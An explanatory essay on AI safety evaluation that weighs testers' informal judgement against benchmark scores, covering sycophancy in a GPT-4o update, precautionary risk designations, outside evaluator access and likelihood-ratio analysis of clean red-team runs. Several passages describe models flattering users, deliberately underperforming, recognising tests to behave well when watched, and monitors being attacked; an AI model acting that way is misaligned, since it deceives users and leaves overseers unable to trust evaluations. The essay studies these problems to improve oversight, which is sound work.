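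The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news articles. They used language models to pick out each informal test and what the reviewer was looking for, and checked the results by hand. Benchmarks fix both the questions and how the answers are judged, but the researchers concluded that vibe-testers adapt both to suit themselves.

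To see whether this matters, Itzhak and colleagues built an automated version. It expands a short description of a user, such as a novice Python student, into a profile of what that person would ask and value. A language model rewrites benchmark questions to suit the profile, and other language models judge pairs of answers from that user's point of view. If only one answer passes the benchmark's correctness tests, it wins. Otherwise, the judges' preferences decide the winner.

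They tried this with four invented users on simple coding problems. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, and an older one, GPT-4o, on one of the two benchmarks.

| Invented user | Against GPT-OSS-20B, original questions | Against GPT-OSS-20B, personalised questions | Against GPT-4o, original questions | Against GPT-4o, personalised questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
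| Beginner | 3% | 77% | 9% | 94% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 55% | 16% | 77% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 43% | 63% | 97% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 58% | 88% | 82% |

For the beginner and the intermediate learner, the preferred model changed in both match-ups. Rewording the questions without adding anything personal moved GPT-5.1's share by at most seven percentage points, so rewording alone didn't cause the change. The judging criteria also mattered, because GPT-5.1 won 3% of the time for the beginner and 91% for the advanced developer, even though all four users had the same original questions. The researchers attribute this to GPT-5.1's tendency to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long answers like a tutor's.

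The shifts were much smaller when the researchers compared two sizes of the Qwen3 model. The judging is also a weak point. Six graduate students checked a sample of the comparisons and agreed with the language-model judges 89% of the time on the original questions. Agreement was low on the personalised questions, where the sample had only eight comparisons. The preferred model changed on those personalised questions, so the changes may partly reflect the judges' own preferences. GPT-5.1 was also one of the judges in its own match-ups. The study shows that the choice of questions and criteria can decide the winner, but it doesn't yet show that real beginners would choose as the simulated one did.

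This supports the testers in one way. Someone who disagrees with a benchmark may have asked different questions for a different purpose, and then the disagreement is information, not just noise. One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview* similarly argues that the few robust benchmarks concentrate on maths, science, reasoning and coding, so a company that cares about business advice or empathy has to try the models on its own tasks.

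If the verdict on a model depends on who is using it, a tester's impression is mainly evidence of how well the model works for people who use it as the tester does. Lambert suspects that many people at leading AI companies use cleverly written prompts or special versions of models, so their experience differs from the average user's. OpenAI says that it hadn't focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. That may be why its testers noticed the tone of HH but not what it could do to someone in distress. Before testers let an impression overrule a score, they should say which users they have in mind and whether they tried the model as those users would.

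### Where hands-on impressions mislead

Testers may also disagree about the same behaviour. Jessica accepts that experts may be better than benchmarks or crowds of users at noticing subtle shifts, but she doubts that their opinions are stable or very informative about how risky an update is. She expects views of what is appropriate to vary from person to person and to change as people learn what the models can do.

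A developer can partly address this by giving testers the old and new versions unlabelled and asking them to write down their impressions before they talk to each other. If most of them independently pick out the same version as worse, the doubt is much harder to dismiss. If they can't tell the versions apart, there is little reason to delay. The comparison doesn't address Jessica's other worry, because testers could all dislike something harmless.

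Some informal tests are bad. Many people ask every new model the same pet questions, often word puzzles that earlier models got wrong. Goedecke, in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, points out that strong models sometimes fail particular trick questions for no clear reason, and that the obvious puzzles have become too easy. A pet question can also stop being a useful test without anyone noticing.

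Willison has long asked new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and for a while the better models tended to draw better pelicans. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, reports that a small model running on his laptop beat Claude Opus 4.7 at the task, although he very much doubted that it was the more powerful or useful of the two. He later described an experiment that found no evidence that companies were training for his question. It tested seven models on 48 combinations of animals and vehicles, three times each, and the models drew pelicans no better than other animals and bicycles no better than other vehicles. Informal tests, like benchmarks, can apparently lose their value even if companies don't train for them.

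Defenders of hands-on testing can reply that experienced testers give the model real work rather than rely on tricks. Goedecke agrees that this is a good way to judge a model, but it is slow, because the tester has to understand the problem well enough to know whether the answer is right. When GPT-5 came out, most people thought it was weak. Three months later, Goedecke preferred a version of it for programming tasks that a model does largely on its own. If early impressions could have blocked the launch, they might have held back a strong model.

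Goedecke also compares judging a model smarter than yourself to judging chess computers. He would lose to those from the early 1980s, so without ratings he couldn't tell that later ones were far better. A tester who finds a new model no more capable than the last may have reached the limit of their ability to judge.

These problems mainly affect judgements of ability. Flattery can become apparent within a few exchanges, and most people have practised recognising it all their lives. That practice matters because intuition tends to be reliable only where people have learned from their mistakes. Testers therefore have a stronger case for overruling good results about how a model behaves than about how capable it is. Even so, they might miss flattery subtler than HH's.

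Dawes's point about selective memory is the hardest objection to answer here, because people remember HH as the time the testers were right. Nobody publishes a review when a tester felt uneasy, the company launched anyway and nothing happened. Lambert says that odd-feeling models are common and that testers can be unsure whether they are imagining the problem. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it describes testers' doubts about only one of them. The testers' unease about HH would mean a lot if it was the only update that worried them, but very little if all five did.

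OpenAI could find out by keeping the kind of record Dawes recommended to clinicians, with every doubt written down before launch. But a developer that blocks every model its testers doubt never learns which doubts were false alarms, because those models never reach the public. A small release to volunteers, like OpenAI's alpha phase, would provide some of that information. OpenAI would have to check more than whether the volunteers liked the model, since the people in the A/B test had liked HH.

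## The view that judgement may raise concern but not lower it

Some evaluators accept informal judgement as a reason for more caution than the published results call for, but not for less. Under their rule, testers' doubts can hold back a model with good scores, but anyone who wants to treat a model as safer than its results suggest must produce evidence that others can check.

Under this rule, concern can still be lowered, but only by evidence that other people can check. Suppose a model does very well on a hacking test that was meant to rule out a dangerous ability. A researcher who has used the model for a month thinks it is too erratic to attack anyone. The developer must set that opinion aside. But if her hunch leads her to check the training data and she finds the test's solutions there, other people can repeat the check and the developer can act on it.

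The rule also covers saturated tests. A developer that declares a model below the threshold after such a test is lowering concern, so it needs checkable evidence. Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the AI research threshold would probably fail this standard, since it relied on a staff survey and METR found that the company's report did not adequately support the conclusion.

Defenders of the rule argue that a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm, that a test can show that a capability exists but not that it is absent, and that developers benefit from reassuring conclusions.

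### The cost of missing a danger

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *D* the harm from releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards, and *F* the cost of adding those safeguards to a harmless one. The developer should add them when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when:

*p* > *F* / (*D* + *F*)

The 1% bar in the discussion of fixed rules is the case where *D* is 99 times *F*. A ratio that large is plausible for a biological weapons threshold.

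This explains why the bar for precaution should be low, but not why a reassuring opinion should count for nothing. Suppose that after the tests, the developer thinks there is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous, and then the researcher says it is too erratic to do harm. If she is four times as likely to say that about a harmless model as about a dangerous one, the probability falls to about 0.5%, and the developer should leave the safeguards off. To ignore her, the developer needs some reason to think her opinion is less informative than that, and the costs aren't such a reason.

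The harm done by a mistake also depends on the kind of release and the kind of precaution. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o within days, but nobody can recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are public. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens affects few users, whereas a six-month delay affects all of them. The argument for letting judgement raise concern but not lower it is strongest when the potential harm is severe and permanent and the precaution is narrow.

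### What a clean test leaves open

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the best-developed version of the argument that evaluations cannot show a capability is absent. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about advanced AI. They argue that a success proves a model can do at least that much, but a failure may only reflect weak elicitation, and evaluators have no principled way to tell when it does.

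Their example is a test of whether models could exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of them. With a better scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 and its experimental scaffold suggests that the problem hasn't gone away.

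Even so, tests can support the useful finding that a determined amateur couldn't use a model for a particular dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse if they were better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. For example, evaluators could work with a version of the model that has had no safety training, or train it specifically on the dangerous task. If skilled people with those advantages fail, amateurs will probably fail too. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators could outperform a hostile state, and they thought the evaluations of 2024 fell well short of what was possible.

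The argument is much stronger for harm that a model might do on its own initiative. A model might use abilities that no human tester managed to draw out, or deliberately do badly on a test. Testers sometimes set up a "honeypot", a situation in which a model could do harm apparently unobserved. If the model takes the opportunity, they have found a problem, but if it doesn't, it may be safe or may have recognised the test.

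A low published score and a tester's failure to get anything dangerous out of a model have the same weakness, which is that a dangerous model can look equally harmless. How far either should lower concern depends on how often that would happen. The published result has the advantage that others can see how hard the evaluators tried, and then try harder. Naptime's developers could improve on the 5% figure because they knew what it measured, whereas "I played with it for a week and it seemed harmless" doesn't give anyone enough detail to do the same.

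However, a developer required to provide checkable evidence might rely on easily checked benchmarks when a trial with people would reveal more about the danger. When the research organisation Epoch AI looked at how AI companies tested for biological risk in 2025, automatically graded question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considered these the only results that outsiders could clearly interpret, because the companies gave too little information about the others. A developer would do better to publish enough about its trials for outsiders to assess them.

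### Precautionary designations

Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated models as riskier than their tests had shown them to be.

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which aim to prevent theft of the model and its use in making weapons of mass destruction. In one of Anthropic's trials, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model as with only the internet. Anthropic said it hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring ASL-3 safeguards, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. The tests put the model near the threshold, and the company judged it too near to release with the ordinary safeguards.

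Anthropic also said it had ruled out the model needing the next level, ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that in 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including detailed "warning sign evaluations". The 2025 policy described the abilities that would require ASL-4 but didn't include those evaluations. Anthropic replied that it had revised the 2023 policy and published the changes. Under the one-way rule, the missing evaluations matter more for ASL-4 than they would for ASL-3, because the claim about ASL-4 was the reassuring one. Readers had no list of warning signs, fixed in advance, to check that claim against.

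In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. OpenAI's safety framework rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but applied the rating and its safeguards anyway. In February 2026 it did the same with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, which became its first release rated High for cyber capabilities. That model had reached all of OpenAI's early-warning scores, so the company couldn't rule out that it was over the threshold.

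The same issue arose with GPT-6 Astra at the next level up, "Critical", which requires safeguards while a model is still in development. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its internal evaluations couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and slowed its work on the model. More than three weeks later, on 1 September, it designated Astra as its first model at that level, so the concern was justified, at least by OpenAI's own assessment.

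In all of these cases the test results were inconclusive, and the developers used their judgement to decide what to do when they couldn't rule out a risk. The cases are good evidence that companies will resolve that kind of doubt toward caution, but they provide little evidence about whether a company would let a tester's unease override a test that the model had clearly passed.

The developers also released every one of these models, either on the day of the designation or, in Astra's case, two days later to selected customers. Releasing a model that might be dangerous implies that its safeguards are good enough, which is a reassuring claim too. Someone who applies the one-way rule consistently has to ask for checkable evidence about the safeguards as well as the capability. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside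 the company, and a similar exercise at OpenAI followed. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Those systems monitor internal work, but the same kind of test would suit the safeguards that block the public's questions about weapons.

### Who gains from reassurance

A developer earns money by releasing models and loses money by delaying them, so its staff can come to believe reassuring things too easily without being dishonest. This is the missing reason to discount the opinion of the researcher who thinks the model is too erratic to be dangerous. If people who want a launch would talk themselves into the same opinion about a dangerous model, the developer learns very little from hers. An employee who raises a concern is speaking against the company's interest, so she is less likely to be raising it for convenience.

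Developers' interests are more mixed, however. Calling a model dangerously capable may also impress customers and investors, because it implies that the model is powerful. A developer may benefit most if people believe that its model is extremely powerful and its safeguards are excellent. If so, evaluators should be most sceptical of informal reassurance about safeguards, and somewhat sceptical of dramatic claims about capability.

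In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper and colleagues examined how companies respond to adverse findings from outside evaluators. They reviewed 449 evaluation reports, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 1,120 findings about frontier models. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 of these met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

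The 86% figure may include warnings that companies acted on. A developer may fix a weakness quietly, because announcing the fix would tell attackers where to look, or correct it in the next model without crediting anyone. The study is therefore better evidence about what outsiders can verify than about what companies do. What outsiders can verify is what matters under the one-way rule, and they usually can't confirm a company's claim that it has dealt with a problem.

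### The terms for outside evaluators

One response is to have people who don't gain from the release do the checking. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both said that outside evaluators should have editorial independence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they worried that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, but that it normally removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

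On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what they cover.

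These terms belong to the highest of three levels that Anthropic is developing.

| Level of access | What evaluators can examine | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow, agreed questions | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can redact and evaluators can publicly object | None named |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff can see | Similar to the second | METR |

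SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. That subject led to the ASL-3 safeguards, yet SecureBio has the weakest right to publish of the outside reviewers. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review. Until then, a worrying conclusion from SecureBio is more credible because Anthropic could have blocked it. A reassuring one deserves less weight than the same conclusion from METR, since readers can't tell whether Anthropic would have blocked a worrying one.

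Independence solves some problems, because outside reviewers can disagree with a developer in public without risking their jobs or the value of their shares. In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. Its main criticism was that the model may have recognised some of the tests, which would make good behaviour on them less reassuring. That criticism weakened a favourable result, and a developer's own staff have less reason to make such criticisms.

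But outsiders face the same technical limits as insiders, so if nobody can draw out a hidden ability, both will miss it. Outsiders also have limited time. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes the arrangement but says "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners. Krell answers that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and work within a decades-old process.

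An evaluator's independence also doesn't oblige the developer to act. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal mechanisms for companies to respond to findings, for someone to verify the response and for evaluators to follow up. METR's right to publish only allows it to report its findings. Nothing in the announced terms requires Anthropic to change anything if it disagrees with a report.

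### What false alarms cost

Critics of the one-way rule point out that its errors also cause harm and are harder to see. A microbiologist whose questions trip a filter may give up and use another model. A security researcher may be unable to test a client's software. Incident reports do not include these people. If the precaution was unnecessary, the developer gained nothing from it.

Repeated warnings can also lead people to ignore them. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High for biology in July 2025 and gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating the following month. Once every major model has the same rating, the rating no longer helps anyone decide which deserves more attention.

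Defenders can limit the burden on users by choosing narrow precautions, such as extra checks on a few kinds of request or a separate route for verified professionals. This addresses the microbiologist's problem well but does less about the weakened warnings. To address those, the developer would have to find out how often its concerns turned out to be right. OpenAI could say whether its concern about Astra was right within weeks, but developers never find out whether most precautions were needed. Once Anthropic had stronger models than Claude Opus 4, it had little reason to settle whether Opus 4 had really needed ASL-3. Settling a few such questions would cost little compared with training a model, and would show whether the company's sense of "too close" is reliable.

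### Whether results can still change anything

A more basic worry is that if judgement can only raise concern, developers will end up ignoring test results. Suppose a tester feels uneasy, so the developer adds a safeguard. A test then finds no problem, but the tester says that perhaps nobody asked the model in the right way. That is always possible, so the developer keeps the safeguard. Over several models the precautions accumulate, and since no test result can remove them, the developer has less reason to run good tests.

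The rule as stated lets reassurance lower concern if others can check it, as they can with a good test. But some defenders combine the rule with the claim that no test can ever show that a model lacks a capability, which leaves nothing that could count as reassurance. They have to give up either the rule or the claim. The sensible course is to accept limited findings, such as that skilled testers working on a version of the model without safety training couldn't get it to do something in a certain number of hours.

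When someone raises a concern, it also helps to decide then how it could be resolved. Suppose a biologist suspects that a model could coach a beginner through a difficult laboratory step. The developer could add a filter at once and commit to a trial within two months, comparing beginners who use the unfiltered model with beginners who use only the internet. The biologist and developer would agree beforehand how small the difference between the groups must be for the filter to be removed. If the difference is smaller than that, the biologist can keep the filter only by naming a new and specific concern. Anthropic similarly said that it might remove or adjust Claude Opus 4's ASL-3 protections if it concluded that the model hadn't crossed the relevant capability threshold.

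This works much less well for a model's behaviour than for its abilities. If a tester suspects that a model behaves well only because it recognises tests, no trial clearly settles the question, so the precaution could stay indefinitely. That may be acceptable for a precaution such as monitoring, which is a small burden on users, but an unresolved suspicion would be a poor reason to withhold a model permanently.

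### The interests of outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have their own reasons to please or alarm people. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that this affected the design of the project, in which companies could withdraw without public notice. It also affected smaller decisions, such as METR's fairly high bar for contesting a redaction. Commercial evaluators are in a similar position if they hope for repeat business. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but it still chooses which evaluators to admit.

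Other incentives encourage evaluators to raise concern. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Donors who fund work on catastrophic AI risk presumably think the risk is serious, and an evaluator that never found anything worrying might struggle to keep their interest. The one-way rule doesn't protect against this, because it lets informal judgement raise concern freely. A developer could reasonably ask outside evaluators, as well as its own testers, for more than a general sense of unease before doing anything costly.

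Publishing the terms helps with both kinds of bias. METR has said its report on Anthropic will describe the scope, access and other limits of its work. Using several evaluators with different sources of income would also help. However, Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring people embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but also prevent evaluators from comparing labs and leave each team more dependent on one company's goodwill.

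A company can influence how a report reads even if it doesn't insist on approving it. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* ("Control instead of safety"), which draws on Reuters, describes how OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the July 2026 incident in which its AI agents attacked the platform Hugging Face. OpenAI also removed non-public information, although the researchers said the main conclusions were the same. More than 200 researchers have since signed an open letter calling for fully independent evaluations, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation.

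When evidence is public, the evaluator's interests matter less, because anyone who suspects bias can repeat the work. But some of the most important evidence can't be public. Anthropic says that some of what it knows about safety could help malicious actors, and the details of a biological weapons trial are an obvious example. Only a few people admitted by the company can check that evidence. Everyone else has to rely on their word, so it matters a great deal who chose them and whether they were free to object.

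## The view that all the evidence should be weighed in one written argument

Some evaluators would put the benchmark scores, the red-teaming results, the testers' doubts and the specialists' opinions into one written argument about how risky a model is. They would give each piece of evidence as much weight as it deserves, with no fixed order of priority between test results and judgement. A tester's unease might outweigh a good score for one model and count for almost nothing for another. This only works if evaluators can say how much weight a piece of evidence deserves in a way that other people can check.

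### How far one observation should move belief

The standard measure of the strength of evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, the estimated probability of an observation if the model is risky divided by its estimated probability if the model is safe. A ratio of 1 means that the observation is equally likely either way, so it is not evidence for either view. A ratio of 4 supports the view that the model is risky as strongly as a ratio of 0.25 supports the view that it is safe.

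The ratio applies to odds, not probabilities. If an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is risky, the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Under Bayes' rule, the evaluator should multiply these *prior odds* by the ratio. An observation with a ratio of 4 makes the odds 1 to 1, which is a probability of 50%.

### What a clean test is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out the ratio for a common published result, in which a model gives no harmful answers on a safety benchmark. Kaur compares the hypothesis that the model gives harmful answers at an elevated rate *a* with the hypothesis that it does so at a lower, acceptable rate *b*. Kaur usually sets *b* at half of *a*, because developers most often claim to have halved the rate.

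A model with harm rate *a* has a probability of 1 − *a* of getting through one prompt without a harmful answer. If the prompts are independent, its probability of getting through *n* of them is (1 − *a*)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio for a clean run is therefore:

[(1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The table shows the ratio for a run of that length with no harmful answers, the ratio for one with a single harmful answer, and how many prompts a run with no harmful answers would need to cut the odds of elevated risk to a tenth.

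| Harm rates compared | Clean run of 520 | One failure in 520 | Prompts needed to cut the odds to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.073 | 0.15 | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 0.997 | 1.99 | 460,514 |

A clean run is strong evidence in the top row but very weak evidence in the bottom two. The rarer the harm, the more likely even the riskier model is to have a clean run of 520 prompts. At a harm rate of 0.1%, it would do so 59% of the time.

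This limits what benchmarks can certify. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most that evaluators could feasibly run. If the elevated rate is below about 1.4 harmful answers per 100,000 prompts, a run of that size with no harmful answers can't even halve the odds. Kaur doesn't claim that help with biological weapons is that rare, because nobody has measured the rate well. But if it is, Kaur argues, developers should stop building larger benchmarks for it and rely on other evidence. If scorers also count borderline answers as harmful, the measured rate goes up and a benchmark may become useful again.

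Kaur also calculates when a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure. For 520 prompts, the clean run is stronger only if the elevated rate is above about 0.13%. For 100,000 prompts, that threshold falls to about 0.0007%.

Kaur says that at a 1% failure rate, a clean run carries 1.4 times the evidence of one observed failure. But one failure in 520 also counts in the model's favour at that rate, since the riskier model would produce about five failures and the safer one two or three. A single failure counts against the model, and a clean run counts more strongly for it, only at rates between roughly 0.13% and 0.27%.

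The comparison changes if the question is whether a model can produce something dangerous at all. Suppose testers get a model to write a working attack, reproduce it, and estimate a 5% chance that their method would wrongly report such a finding. The likelihood ratio for that finding is 20. The ratio for a run that finds no such attack is close to 1, however many prompts it uses, because a capable model might rarely show the ability in response to them. This supports the claim that a test can show that a capability exists but not that it is absent.

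### The eight test suites, and the assumptions

Kaur compared eight widely used test suites with these limits, using the number of prompts in each suite and harm rates that Kaur assumed from published estimates. Kaur did not run the suites for this comparison.

Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, enough to catch a model with a 1% harm rate at least 95% of the time. None has the almost 3,000 needed to catch a model with a 0.1% harm rate that often. Such a model would get a clean result 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

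The suites are worse at showing that one model is safer than another. Evaluators would need to give each model about 3,700 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. The largest suite, SafetyBench, has 2,100 prompts and would detect the drop 59% of the time, compared with 23% for AdvBench.

Kaur acknowledges that putting all eight suites on one scale is a simplification. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, while another suite measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

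The formula also assumes that prompts are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many variations on one template. A model that handles one variation safely will probably handle the others safely too. Under Kaur's approximate correction, 520 prompts in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, count as about 153 independent prompts. The ratio of 0.073 in the top row would become about 0.46, which is much weaker evidence.

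Published reports rarely let readers make this correction. In 2023 Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were bad, so readers can't work out how often a user would get one.

Evaluators must also assume that a benchmark's prompts resemble those the model will receive in use. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real questions people had asked chatbots, and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

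The same reasoning applies to red-teaming, where evaluators need to know how often testers break safe models as well as risky ones. Suppose a red team can break 90% of risky models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a new model, the ratio is 0.11. In the second row of the table, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that. If the team could instead break 85% of safe models, five separate failed attempts would be weaker evidence than that single one. An attempt here means a whole campaign, however many prompts it includes, because testers choose each prompt based on the last answer.

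To find these rates, evaluators have to try the same method on models whose risk they already know. Kaur says developers often build suitable models but almost never report the rates.

### Adding a tester's doubt

An evaluator can treat an experienced tester's doubt in the same way. In the following example, the prior odds and the tester's record are invented, and the ratios for the test come from Kaur's formula.

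Suppose the prior odds that a model has an elevated risk are 1 to 4. The tester has flagged 60% of the models that turned out to be riskier and 15% of those that turned out to be safer, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4. She flags the new model, which has also had a clean run of 520 prompts.

If the harm rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the likelihood ratio for the clean run is 0.77. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 by 0.77 for the clean run and by 4 for the flag gives odds of 0.77, or a probability of about 44%. Without the flag, the probability would have been 16%.

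If the harm rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio for the clean run is 0.073. The odds are 0.25 × 0.073 × 4 = 0.073, or a probability of about 7%. Without the flag, the probability would have been 2%.

The flag multiplies the odds by four in both cases, but it matters far more in the first because the clean run left so much uncertainty. The question of whether testers should be able to overrule good results therefore has a different answer in each case, even with the same tester and the same score.

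Whether the flag changes the decision also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If missing a danger is three times as bad as adding needless safeguards, the developer should add them when the probability of danger is above 25%. The flag then changes the decision in the first case but not in the second. A biological weapons threshold might call for a bar of 1%, and the developer should then add safeguards in both cases, with or without the flag.

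Both ratios must concern the same risk. The testers who disliked the tone of OpenAI's GPT-4o update had evidence about flattery, so multiplying it by the result of a test about weapons would be a mistake.

### When the tester already knows the score

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that, among equally risky models, those that pass the test are just as likely to worry the tester as those that fail.

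Suppose she sees the clean score before she tries the model, feels reassured and raises no concern. On her usual record, she stays silent about 40% of riskier models and 85% of safer ones, so her silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.47. In the first case, an evaluator who counted her silence as evidence would lower the probability of elevated risk from 16% to 8%. But if she was silent only because of the score, the evaluator has counted the clean run twice, and the probability should stay at 16%.

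Knowing the score can distort a flag too. A tester who distrusts perfect scores might flag every model that gets one. Her flag would then have a ratio of 1, and the correct answer would be 16%, not the calculated 44%. Another tester might find a perfect score reassuring but see something so bad that she objects anyway. Her flag should then get a ratio higher than 4. The evaluator can't tell which ratio to use without knowing how each tester behaves after seeing a score. It is much simpler to get each tester's opinion in writing before she sees any results.

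Even this doesn't help if the model passes the benchmark and impresses the tester only because it recognises that it is being tested and behaves well. Kaur points out that when all the evidence depends on one such strategy, collecting more can't reveal what the strategy hides.

### Making judgement fit to count

Few testers have a record like the one in the example. Other fields have developed methods, called *structured expert elicitation*, for getting usable estimates from experts who lack such a record.

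The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by testing them. The organisers ask questions from the experts' field whose answers they know but the experts don't. Each expert gives a best estimate and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. An expert is well calibrated if about nine in ten of their ranges contain the true answer. The organisers give more weight to experts who are well calibrated and whose ranges are narrow enough to be useful, and may give no weight to the others. They then use these weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions they care about.

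An AI developer could take its test questions from trials that it has finished but not yet published. For example, it could ask biologists how many critical errors people made when they planned an experiment with the previous model. It could then ask the best-calibrated biologists about the new one: "Out of ten models that could coach a beginner through this procedure, how many would give the answer you have just seen? Out of ten that couldn't, how many would?" Dividing the first number by the second gives a likelihood ratio. But experts who do well on the test questions may not do well on a danger unlike any in past trials.

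The *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, addresses how experts influence each other. The experts give their estimates and reasons separately and anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone a summary, and they revise their estimates, repeating this for a few rounds. Nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in a meeting, and someone who knows an important fact can still persuade the others. But the experts may move towards the majority just because it is the majority, so the coordinator should keep the first-round answers.

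A more recent approach turns experts' reasoning into written standards that other people can apply. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI does this. Forum AI screens experts by looking at how they reason about cases it has already scored and about ambiguous ones. It then interviews senior experts about particular AI answers, drafts standards from what the interviews have in common, and asks other experts to apply them. If those experts keep disagreeing about a standard, the company rewrites it.

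Experts used such standards to judge whether AI answers about the news were neutral. Their agreement was 0.72, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This makes the judgement easier to reproduce, but it could still be wrong, since experts can share a mistake. The company is also assessing its own method.

Groups that write medical treatment guidelines use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate their certainty in a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials normally start at high and observational studies at low. The group then lowers the rating for any of five reasons, which carry over to AI quite easily.

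| Reason to lower the rating | What it means | A possible case in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The method could have favoured one answer | Graders knew which plans people had written with the model |
| Inconsistency | Studies disagree and nobody can explain why | A model looks dangerous on one virology test and harmless on another |
| Indirectness | The study asked a somewhat different question | A multiple-choice test stands in for help in a laboratory |
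| Imprecision | There are too few cases | A trial has twenty participants |
| Publication bias | Unwelcome studies may be missing | A developer publishes only some of its tests |

Guideline writers who use GRADE also distinguish expert evidence from expert opinion. Expert evidence is what experts have observed, such as a surgeon's report that 3 of the 40 patients she operated on had a certain complication. Expert opinion is what they conclude from evidence, such as her view that the operation is too dangerous. Guideline writers can collect observations from many surgeons, rate them and compare them with published studies. They don't count the opinion as further evidence, because it rests on observations and trials they may already be counting.

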